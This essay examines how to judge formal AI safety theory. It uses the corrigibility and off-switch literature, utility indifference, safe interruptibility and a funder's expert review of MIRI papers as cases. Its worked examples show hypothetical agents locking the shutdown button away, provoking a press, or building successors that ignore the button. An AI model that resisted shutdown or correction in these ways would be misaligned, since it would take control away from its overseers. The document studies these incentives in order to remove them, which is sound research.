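# How to evaluate the usefulness of formal theory in AI safety research

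## What is formal theory in AI safety, and what is it supposed to do?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including harm their builders did not intend. Much of it is experimental, meaning that researchers train a model, test it and report what it did. Formal theory is the part that mainly produces precise definitions, mathematical models and proofs about those models. Its value is hard to judge because the systems it studies are often idealised or do not exist yet. A theorem about an imaginary agent might matter a great deal for real systems or not at all, and the mathematics looks much the same in both cases.

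A theorem is a proven statement that if certain assumptions hold, a certain conclusion always follows. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, gives the long side of a right-angled triangle from the two short ones, assuming the triangle lies on a flat surface. The formula gives the wrong length for a large triangle drawn on a globe, but the theorem is still true because it only covers flat surfaces. Theorems in AI safety work the same way. A typical assumption is that an agent always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and a typical conclusion concerns what such an agent would do about its own off switch. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but checking it can't establish whether any real system resembles that agent.

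Formal theory also requires translating an ordinary question, such as whether a machine would let people turn it off, into definitions precise enough to prove things about. This step is called formalisation, and the original question is called the intended question. The definitions can fail to capture the intended question in many ways.

### From an off switch to a formal problem

An AI system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off. A capable enough system could work this out and act on it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This safeguard only adds a step to the AI's plan, which now has to include getting control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

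*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turns this worry into a small model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. The programmers supply one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. Pressing the button switches the agent from the first to the second.

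Suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the agent, that shutting down is worth 0, and that the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can leave the button alone or lock the door to the button room. Locking it uses up 1 unit of normal work and cuts the probability of a press to one tenth.

- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Lock the door: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

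So the agent locks the door because of the payoffs alone, with nothing in the model resembling a survival instinct. A larger payoff for shutting down would remove this incentive, but a payoff of 30 creates another. Leaving the button alone is now worth 20, while provoking the programmers until they press it (again with a penalty of 1 and a nine in ten chance of success) is worth 27.9. Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent has a reason to prevent the press below some threshold and a reason to cause it above some threshold, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. With these numbers the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25, and any payoff between them is safe against these two tricks. As the penalty for using the tricks shrinks, the safe range narrows towards exactly 10. The programmers would have to know that figure beforehand, and it would go out of date whenever the agent's prospects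 changed.

"Utility indifference" is Armstrong's idea for making the correction automatic. In the variation that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that sees the button pressed receives its shutdown payoff plus an adjustment f, which depends on the action a that it took at the start:

f(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses, given a) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses, given a)

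The added term compensates the agent for the work it loses, and the subtracted term cancels whatever it would have gained from shutting down. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 to the agent and locking the door is worth 9, whether or not anybody presses the button. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, and it shuts down if somebody presses it.

Armstrong's first version still failed, because of the minus sign in its adjustment. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on an AI alignment website, credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Suppose the agent is writing control software for building machinery. If the software obeys the shutdown button, normal work is worth 10. If the software ignores the button, the agent saves a little effort and normal work is worth 10.1, but the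 machines would keep running after a press, which the shutdown function scores at −1000. Because the adjustment subtracts that score, it rises from 10 to 1010.1 and cancels the loss. The agent then expects 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed, so it writes the software that ignores the button. According to Arbital, avoiding this produces an agent that does not approve of its own future versions recalculating the adjustment, which is no better in a system able to rewrite itself.

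Soares and colleagues proved the matching result for their own variation: the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to preserve its shutdown behaviour in the machines and programs it creates. Armstrong had partly anticipated this. His 2010 paper gives a short and correct proof that the agent is indifferent to the event, followed by a page of unproved remarks on self-improving AI systems. There he wrote that it "feels evident" the agent would keep its indifference, then warned that this was not automatically true.

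In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) offered a later version of the idea as an agent with no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. Soares and colleagues held that this version avoids the machinery problem but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and they worked out an example in their own variation. A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent counts the plan as worth 10. It acts as though committing to press the button on tails could make the coin land heads.

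Yudkowsky still counted the failed proposal as progress. An appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) excerpts an email in which he explained why. He described safety work as crossing a series of gaps. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the off switch. Then they see that utility indifference is an open problem, later they solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later they find a version that works with the machine learning methods of the day. Armstrong's paper took people across the first gap, from the joke to the open problem. Yudkowsky thought that a student who has seen both the idea and its refutation knows better than to build the naive version.

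He was defending his own institute's research, in correspondence that partly went to a funder, and his standard is easy to meet because it counts refuted proposals as successes. But part of his claim can be checked. By 2015 the shutdown problem had five written conditions, so two people who disagreed about a proposed solution could settle part of the disagreement by calculation, which they couldn't do with only an informal description of the problem.

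### Correct, hard, relevant

We can ask three questions about a theorem. Is the proof correct? Was the result hard to get, meaning that a competent specialist would need much skill and time to obtain it? Is it relevant, meaning that the answer to the formal question bears on the intended one? People easily confuse these questions because a long, correct proof is impressive and makes everything else about the work seem better. They also make the opposite mistake, assuming that a four-line proof can't have led to anything useful.

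The indifference theorems show clearly how judgements of correctness, difficulty and relevance differ. A patient reader with school algebra can confirm that the theorems are correct. They are not hard, since the central proof in *Corrigibility* only shows that two conditional averages are equal. People disagree about their relevance, at more than one level. Soares and colleagues conceded that their model assumes a satisfactory definition of "shutting down", an assumption they called unrealistic. It is unclear, for example, what a machine should do halfway through putting up a building, when stopping at once could endanger the people nearby. They also said that they had no plan to fit literal buttons to real agents. They hoped a toy problem would teach them how to remove bad incentives in general, and they thought it quite likely that the eventual framework would look nothing like theirs.

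A reader of the Arbital page questioned that hope. The reader wrote that the problem was studied because of an intuition that willingness to be corrected should follow from some kind of intellectual humility that researchers do not yet know how to model. Balancing payoffs around a button, the reader argued, treats a symptom and does not address humility "at all, no matter how well it works out". This objection concerns the choice of formalisation, so even a perfect solution to the formal problem would not be evidence for or against it.

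In practice, too, a paper can do well on one of these judgements and poorly on another. Before a funder sent one of MIRI's papers to outside experts in 2016, Soares, who was then at the institute, predicted that the typical reviewer would find the mathematics correct, doubt that it had been hard, and not quite see what problem the paper addressed or whether it bore on that problem. Such a review is of little use to a reader who wants a single grade for the paper, but it does show which of the judgements are in dispute.

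### The jobs that theory can do

Relevance also depends on what the theory is meant to do. Researchers use formal work for at least six purposes, and a result can fail at one while doing well at another.

The most modest aim of formal theory is to clarify a concept, which people at MIRI call deconfusion. *Corrigibility* is an example. Its five conditions are that the agent shuts down on request, has no reason to prevent the request, has no reason to cause it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its normal work. Clarification succeeds if people who used to talk past each other can tell whether a proposal meets the conditions and notice when the conditions conflict.

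Sometimes the aim of formal theory is to show that something is possible. One working construction is enough for this, even if it is slow or strange. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither betrays. Soares cites a 2016 paper by Andrew Critch as an answer to the question of whether realistic agents that are not copies of one another can cooperate in a single round without becoming exploitable. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, is a larger result of this kind.

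Other theorems show that an approach cannot work. One example is the result about the building machinery, which Soares and colleagues traced to a direct conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary goal-pursuer until someone presses the button cannot also make sacrifices beforehand to keep the button working. Such a result saves researchers effort by letting them drop a whole family of designs or see which requirement they have to give up. But it holds only under its assumptions, and Soares and colleagues raised the possibility of abandoning one of theirs, utility maximisation, altogether.

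Prediction is a more demanding purpose for theory. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied what happens when operators repeatedly interrupt a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. Arbital's summary of their work compares two standard learning rules. Under Q-learning, the agent values a situation by the best action it could take next, so interruptions do not lower its estimate. SARSA uses what actually happened next, so the agent may learn to avoid places where people tend to interrupt it. The theory succeeds if both programs behave as it implies when they are run, preferably in settings more complicated than the model. The agents in the paper are interruptible largely because they cannot conceive of being interrupted, and a more capable system probably could. The paper therefore probably does not solve the off-switch problem in general, though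 according to Arbital, press reports treated it as if it did. The power-seeking theorems, on whether agents with many different goals would tend to keep their options open, are also meant to predict behavior.

Theory can also propose a method, as Armstrong did in 2010. Debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, is another example. A method succeeds if someone can build it and it keeps working when the system it is applied to becomes good at getting around it. Armstrong's method failed that test on paper, before anyone had spent money on implementing it. The same five pages did rather well as clarification, which makes Yudkowsky's verdict on them less odd than it sounds.

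The most ambitious job of formal theory is to support a proof that a particular running system has a particular safety property, under assumptions that engineers can check. Nothing in the off-switch literature comes close to this. Soares describes some early groundwork, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof mechanically). They implemented a form of reflection in HOL, which let it reason to a limited degree about its own reasoning. A program that rewrites itself would need something like this to verify its next version. Soares said that nobody meant to build practical AI out of theorem provers. He hoped to encourage the people who write verification software to develop tools for systems that adapt, so several steps remain between the paper and any assurance about a real machine.

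### Agent foundations and the question of tests

Most of these examples come from agent foundations, the part of AI safety theory that studies reasoning, decision and goals in idealised agents. Outsiders often ask its researchers which experiments they plan to run. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) tries to explain why he finds this question hard to answer. He describes ordinary science as starting from an observed phenomenon and looking for a theory that fits, and ordinary mathematics as starting from axioms that need not describe the world. His own work is about agents, which are things in the world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he is not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. The agents that worry him do not exist, and building one to study it would be reckless. He also doesn't think he is short of data, because he argues that people already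 know how computation and learning algorithms work but don't understand what follows from that.

Altair's model for this is computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can and cannot calculate. It applies to every computer, whatever it is made of, and he thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked it out without the transistor. He adds that much of the theory of quantum computing came before the machines. Two commenters on the post disputed his claim that Alan Turing developed computability theory in order to build better computers. They said Turing was working on a problem in pure logic and the engineering came afterwards. Altair replied that he was not very confident of the point. If the commenters are right, the case for pure theory is hardly weaker, but the example no longer shows someone setting out to understand a technology in advance and succeeding.

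A longer and angrier reply, from a commenter whose name no longer appears, criticized the choice of example. Computation has a short and elegant definition, but many other notions that seem intuitively clear have never been given one, and comparing agency with computation assumes that agency can be. The same commenter pointed out that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and can both be studied. A defender, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a large share of scientific progress comes from concepts developed by thinking rather than measuring, such as Turing machines and information theory. That is a fair reply to the charge that such work almost never succeeds, but it doesn't help anyone tell in advance which theories will.

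Nate Showell raised a more fundamental objection by comparing agent foundations with string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings at energies far beyond any experiment. He wrote that both fields are untestable because of the subjects they chose to study, which are extreme energies in string theory and idealised superintelligence in agent foundations. In his view, researchers then use real particles, or real people and AI systems, mainly to fit the theory after the fact. Early computer scientists could expect to test their ideas on machines, but Showell sees no such prospect for agent foundations.

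Altair replied that this misdescribes his aim, which is to develop a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This seems to conflict with his own post, where he wrote that experiments on existing models are no use to him because those models do not display what he is trying to understand. Showell asked to see the predictions. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, offered one of his own. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at approximating an idealised form of induction from algorithmic information theory, and a later test apparently supported this. Wyeth called the link to agent foundations very loose and said he would like to see a follow-up.

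How strong an objection the comparison with string theory is depends on what the theory is for. A theorem that rules out a design can be useful without experiments, as long as someone might otherwise have tried the design, and the indifference results met that condition within five years. For a theory meant to predict what AI systems will do, Showell's demand is right, and a single loosely connected success does not meet it. Altair accepts more of this than his post suggests. He says he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more.

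## What happened when a funder had agent foundations papers reviewed by experts?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found the research hard to assess. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, often on questions that belonged to no particular subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge its work. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually thorough review, asking experts to read particular papers and answer set questions about them, and asking MIRI to predict the results beforehand.

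### Five results and two groups of readers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL, about software that reasons about its own reasoning. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. They were *Inductive Coherence*; a paper on learning from delayed feedback; an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy; and the logical induction result, which MIRI had not yet written up.

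The funder had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff rather than simply MIRI's five best pieces of work, because it wanted to know what another hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that one of its reviewers, Paul Christiano, might have worked on. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and the delayed-feedback paper as a single result, and his own top five included a paper on agents that have to predict one another. He thought that paper had a better chance of impressing outsiders than any of the papers selected.

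Four technical advisers to the funder, the AI researchers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, read the written papers, two to each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven outside computer science professors and one outside graduate student. Three papers had two outside reviews each, and the HOL paper had one because suitable reviewers were hard to find. The funder did not explain why eight outside reviewers produced seven reviews. Logical induction had no outside review because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and each wrote a review. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, especially its relevance to AI safety.

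The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. The funder asked the outsiders whether the results were new, whether the arguments held up, and how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results, with sample answers ranging from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of a few people in the field. It also asked whether the results improved understanding of good reasoning under deductive limitations, meaning reasoning by someone who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. That was the only question about significance, and the outsiders did not have to judge whether the work would make AI safer. That was mainly a question for the advisers, who had to say whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, how far the paper got past it, and how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safety.

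Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five from outsiders and four from advisers. They cover the HOL paper, *Inductive Coherence* and the delayed-feedback paper. The funder did not publish the reviews of logical induction or the reviews of Kosoy's draft, which it described as very mixed.

### The paper that impressed its reviewers

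The HOL paper starts from a problem about software that updates itself. For example, an operating system might be allowed to rewrite its own code but never to overwrite a certain file. Before it installs a new version, it should check a proof that the new version will leave the file alone. The new version must later check its own replacement in the same way, so the old version needs some basis for relying on the proofs the new one will accept. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the most direct solution, because a consistent logical system this powerful cannot prove its own consistency.

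Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by stacking systems in layers, each of which can approve a slightly weaker one. They assumed the existence of a certain number of inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist. If a statement can be proved inside HOL's model of itself by assuming n of these sets, then it is also true outside the model, assuming n + 1. A system that starts with ten layers of trust can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, and so on until no layers are left.

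Mathematicians had used inaccessible cardinals in roughly this way before, but the outside reviewer knew of no earlier working system that supported a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, since it requires knowledge of mathematical logic and skill in writing software. One of those 20 could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though the design decisions would be harder to predict. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and recommended support for further work, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any self-updating program. They had also apparently not built a checker inside HOL for actual proofs, which such a program would need.

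Both advisers whose reviews are public said they were not well qualified to judge the technical side. One still thought the paper looked the most impressive of the MIRI work they knew, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. If people built AI out of theorem provers instead, the adviser thought it would probably take much longer, so the problem would be less urgent. The adviser also thought there seemed to be easier solutions, such as adding a fixed number of axioms that let each system trust the next.

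The other adviser rated the paper "fairly typical" of safety research. This adviser thought its assumptions about future AI were somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety work, but that the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, was considerably stronger. The adviser was still sceptical, partly because a system that reasons with probabilities could learn to trust itself as people do, from evidence of its past reliability.

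Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not run on logic, and that by default nobody would prove strong claims about it. But he did not think that rules of thumb solved the problem. He argued that a rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, and that if the ideal method breaks down when it reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too. He thought a fixed stock of trust axioms would remove the immediate difficulty but not its underlying cause.

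He thought the real disagreement was about two other questions. He believed that it would be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI arrived first. He guessed that the advisers were more optimistic about safety without that understanding, and less optimistic about the influence of basic research. An expert on proof assistants has no special authority on either question, and improving the HOL paper would not have answered them.

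### Two papers that did not

*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them the longer they run. Classical probability theory allows only 0 or 1 for the probability that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, because the digit isn't left to chance, but a person who can't compute it would sensibly say one tenth. The programs' probabilities should eventually be coherent, which means, for example, that those for the ten possible values of a digit add up to 1. No program can compute a fully coherent set for all the statements of arithmetic, so Garrabrant and his colleagues asked for a series of estimates that approaches coherence, added some conditions on how the estimates should behave along the way, and proved that a program can meet them.

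Their program is very slow. An outside reviewer noted that its running time is double-exponential, which means roughly that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If stage n took 2^(2^n) steps, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer suspected that any other program meeting the conditions would be similarly slow. Soares answered that the existing formal ideals of inductive reasoning cannot be computed at all, so to him the main significance of the double-exponential running time was that the method is computable.

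The same reviewer could not see why these conditions were the right ones. One concerns endless sequences of statements in which each statement implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason for a decision-maker to care about such sequences. A user who stopped the program early also could not tell how close its estimate was to the final value, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no general procedure could determine this.

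The other outside reviewer asked for natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. Soares agreed that the paper needed some and supplied one. The standard axioms for whole numbers include infinitely many about induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so the probability that they are all true is zero, much like the chance that endless coin flips all land heads. Such a method can't be used to work out what follows if the axioms hold.

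An adviser objected on safety grounds that a program satisfying the paper's conditions could be dangerous if someone stops it early, because the conditions allow it to be certain of something it has not proved, provided it would correct the mistake with more time. The adviser thought a program that misses some pattern in mathematics may be harmless as long as its probabilities reflect how little it has worked out. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, in which researchers found that this learning rule systematically overestimates how good situations are and developed a version that fixes the fault and performs better. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but he expected machine learning researchers to do such work anyway and thought MIRI could add more on questions they were likely to neglect.

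The delayed-feedback paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, studies a forecaster that predicts the results of longer and longer computations and can consult a collection of experts, or prediction strategies. Long delays in learning the results make it impossible for the forecaster to do nearly as well as the best expert. If the nth answer arrives e^n steps late, for example, the forecaster has seen only 13 answers after a million steps, far too few to tell which expert to follow. The paper's positive result needs the strong assumption that one expert always makes the best prediction possible given what has been observed so far. Under that assumption and a technical condition on how errors are scored, an algorithm exists whose predictions eventually match that expert's.

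One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof and concluded that its validity could not be established, though it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. For example, Garrabrant and his co-authors applied a bound that holds for any fixed number to a random number. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor published clarifications that confirmed two other disputed steps, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares did not say in his reply whether the clarifications also addressed the step involving the random number.

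This reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when studying a question about limited computing power. The reviewer also asked why Garrabrant and his co-authors had not tried a simple standard method, which averages the experts' predictions and gives more weight to experts with better records. Soares had a definite answer to this, because the paper includes an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, answers come in ever longer batches, and a single coin toss settles each batch. After a long batch of heads, the standard method is almost certain that the next batch will also be heads, even though it depends on a new toss.

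The paper's two outside reviewers gave very different estimates of its difficulty. The one who found the gaps thought an expert such as a postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. *Inductive Coherence* has no outside estimate, because one of its outside reviewers left the question blank and the other felt unable to judge. Counting the HOL paper, the published record contains three outside estimates of difficulty.

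### How the predictions fared

Before the reviews began, Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". The reviewers did not use these categories, so matching their comments to them takes some interpretation.

| Paper | Forecast for an outside reviewer (good / meh / bad) | Outside reviews | Advisers on its promise for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 10% / 65% / 25% | One, favourable | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
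| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two, both unimpressed | One, between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Delayed feedback | 8% / 57% / 35% | Two, both critical | One, either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

His percentages imply an average of about 0.7 "good" reviews out of five, and one arrived. That is a reasonable match, but five reviews can hardly show whether he was skilled or lucky. He did worse on the details. The favourable review went to a paper that he had expected most outsiders not to understand, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delayed-feedback result incorrect. He did predict complaints that the paper ignored standard simplifications. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and mostly in line with his predictions, which it said he had held with low confidence.

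According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the funder could learn very little from unimpressed reviewers, because their reviews would have been much the same either way. But a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction. The argument is also much weaker for Dewey, who had 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI's staff and still doubted in 2017 that the theory would apply to real AI systems. Open Philanthropy said it had found no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

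### Hard, easy and useful

The reviews of the HOL paper show most clearly that the experts judged difficulty separately from relevance. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people were ready to start such a project. An adviser found it more impressive than any other MIRI work they knew, but doubted it would ever matter for safety. An adviser also called the delayed-feedback paper "less promising than usual", and one reviewer thought a graduate student could get its main results in a day or two.

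That adviser did not separate the two judgements, however. The adviser gave the delayed-feedback paper a low rating because its technical contribution seemed too small. This is sensible if the paper told people nothing new, since such a paper can't help anyone, but not if the contribution seemed small only because the proof was easy. The adviser complained partly that the result followed from well-known facts about learning and partly that it was not very difficult, and it is unclear from the review how much each point counted.

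The work that followed these papers favours MIRI on at least one point. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the delayed-feedback paper was compelling alone, but he thought they were interesting for how they fitted together. One gives a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other gives a way to learn from patterns in their truth. The simplest methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible, and according to MIRI, trying to combine them led directly to logical induction. An outside reviewer had written that the delayed-feedback paper would not lead to significant future work. Logical induction already existed by then, but the reviewer had no way of knowing about it.

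One adviser came closer, remarking in a review of *Inductive Coherence* that MIRI's trouble reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, and that they could imagine it leading somewhere. So a careful reader could notice the useful part, though it was hard to see from either paper alone. Yudkowsky's advance comment that usable safety techniques would probably have very simple cores also fits with an easy paper proving fruitful. But the successor was also theory, so this episode is evidence that easy results can lead to better mathematics, but it doesn't show whether any of it helps with safety.

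The review also could not test the advisers' doubts about relevance, which rested on expectations about how people would build AI. It covered three papers from one institute, and outsiders estimated the difficulty of only two, so it cannot show how often difficulty and relevance diverge.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how much productivity the reviewed work represented as a whole. Its summary of their discussion compared the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more in that time. Reviewers had generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the HOL paper and Kosoy's draft.

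The funder assessed the research's relevance separately from its comparison of the output with a student's. Its advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some advisers thought that versions of the research could still have significant value. Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic, which the funder considered a reason to be less confident in its own conclusion.

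Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its reservations about the research. It instead made a $500,000 grant, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates to August 2016. Open Philanthropy said a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

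The size of the grant is a poor measure of what the reviewers thought of the theorems, because the funder also weighed many things that had little to do with the papers. MIRI had helped to draw attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values when few others were writing about it. Supporting it would bring more people and a wider range of approaches into a small field. The funder also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff because they had spent a lot of time on the review. But it worried that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject, and that MIRI's staff had very little practical experience of machine learning.

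### One enthusiastic review

Fourteen months later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, five-sixths of the annual sum the funder had turned down in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget and depended on MIRI's ability to raise the rest elsewhere.

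The first reason Open Philanthropy gave was a single very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The reviewer, an unnamed machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and at least one of the funder's close advisers rated them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it also had several other AI safety grants and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

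Its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research on balance, but after one favourable opinion it found much more support for the claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One favourable opinion is weak evidence about what experts in general think, especially when a funder has already asked many of them. For this narrower claim, though, one excellent researcher who sees something important can reasonably count for more than several who don't, because a funder looking for rare large successes expects most experts to be unconvinced by most of its bets. Open Philanthropy did not publish the review, so nobody outside could check the reasoning.

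The 2017 decision also shows little sign that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about the papers from 2016. When it gave MIRI a further $2.65 million in 2019, it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it based the amount on the combined judgements of a committee.

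## Does the difficulty of a proof show the value of the result?

Difficulty is one of the few things about a theorem that an outsider can judge. A computer scientist with no opinion on how advanced AI will work can still estimate how long a colleague would need to reach the same result. Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers for this estimate in 2016. Some researchers treat such estimates as a rough guide to value. Others expect the most useful ideas in AI safety to look easy, and think a hard proof may be a bad sign.

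### What a hard proof is evidence of

Someone who invents a formal problem can make it as easy as they like. A commenter called Kirk described how this happens in theoretical computer science, in a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog post *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory* (2008), which had started a long argument about difficulty. In Kirk's account, a hard problem resists many people's efforts and earns its field a good reputation. Then someone changes it into a problem that sounds the same but avoids the real obstacle, and solves that one. AI safety theorists face the same temptation because they usually choose their own formal problems. A hard proof gives some protection against this, since it shows at least that the theorem does more than restate its definitions.

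A difficult proof also shows that its author is good at mathematics, and reviewers can confirm this without sharing the author's views about AI. An anonymous commenter in the same argument wrote that reviewers often agree that a difficult proof contains something non-trivial, but doubted that they would agree on which ideas were important, and thought they could be completely wrong even if they did. The 2016 reviews partly support this. The two outside reviewers of MIRI's delayed-feedback paper disagreed about how long its results would take to derive, but neither thought it very hard.

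A funder might also consider difficulty when estimating what a grant adds, but they have to know how many people are working on the question as well. If any graduate student could derive a result in two days, someone else will probably publish it before long, but even an easy result can go unfound for years if nobody is looking for it. In his reply to the 2016 reviews, Soares thought MIRI's most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", on questions that suited no established field. One of his examples was Critch's work on cooperation, which applied a theorem from mathematical logic to game theory.

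### Yudkowsky's case for simple ideas

Yudkowsky argued against treating difficulty as a sign of value in the email that defended Armstrong's failed proposal as progress. He expected that any technique people could use in a safe AI would probably have a "very simple" core. It would take about three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not spent five years struggling with the problem would think they could have come up with it themselves.

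Yudkowsky compared this with causal models, in which researchers draw arrows from causes to effects and use the diagram to work out what would happen if someone intervened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved many clever and difficult results about these models, but the basic idea is simple. Yudkowsky thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems so clearly that people could see they were open, and then from the simpler properties of a solution. He did not expect the complicated parts to carry over to real AI systems.

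He was harsher about hard proofs. He wrote that people who compete to look impressive drift towards problems where they can produce proofs that show off their intelligence. When MIRI's own current solution to a problem looked like that kind of proof, he thought its researchers were "flailing around" and using complicated results to improve their understanding slightly. By that standard, the difficulty that impressed the HOL paper's outside reviewer would be a sign that MIRI did not yet understand the subject well.

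An idea can be easy to follow and still very hard to find. Yudkowsky's example took five years to find and three paragraphs to explain. Reviewers see only the three paragraphs, so they are likely to underrate the work behind them.

A field sometimes reaches its simple ideas through complicated work. Mikkel Thorup, another commenter on Aaronson's post, gave the example of the k-median problem, which is to place a fixed number of facilities so that customers' total distance to the nearest one is as small as possible. Researchers took a long time to find the first method that always comes within a constant factor of the best answer, and longer still to make other standard techniques work. They produced many complicated solutions before they arrived at several simple ones. The complicated papers did reflect an immature understanding, as Yudkowsky's view implies, but a funder who had refused to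 pay for them might never have got the simple solutions.

His expectation was also a forecast about techniques that nobody had built, and it doesn't help anyone choose between ideas. Even if every usable safety technique turns out to be simple, most simple ideas will still be useless, so simplicity is no better a guide to relevance than difficulty is.

### The same argument in computer science

Aaronson had published his post on behalf of ten theoretical computer scientists, including himself, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp. They worried that programme committees, the researchers who choose papers for conferences, gave most weight to technical achievement and little to concepts, and treated simplicity as a drawback. They used "conceptual contribution" to mean something a researcher can explain briefly, with little notation, that still changes how other people see a subject.

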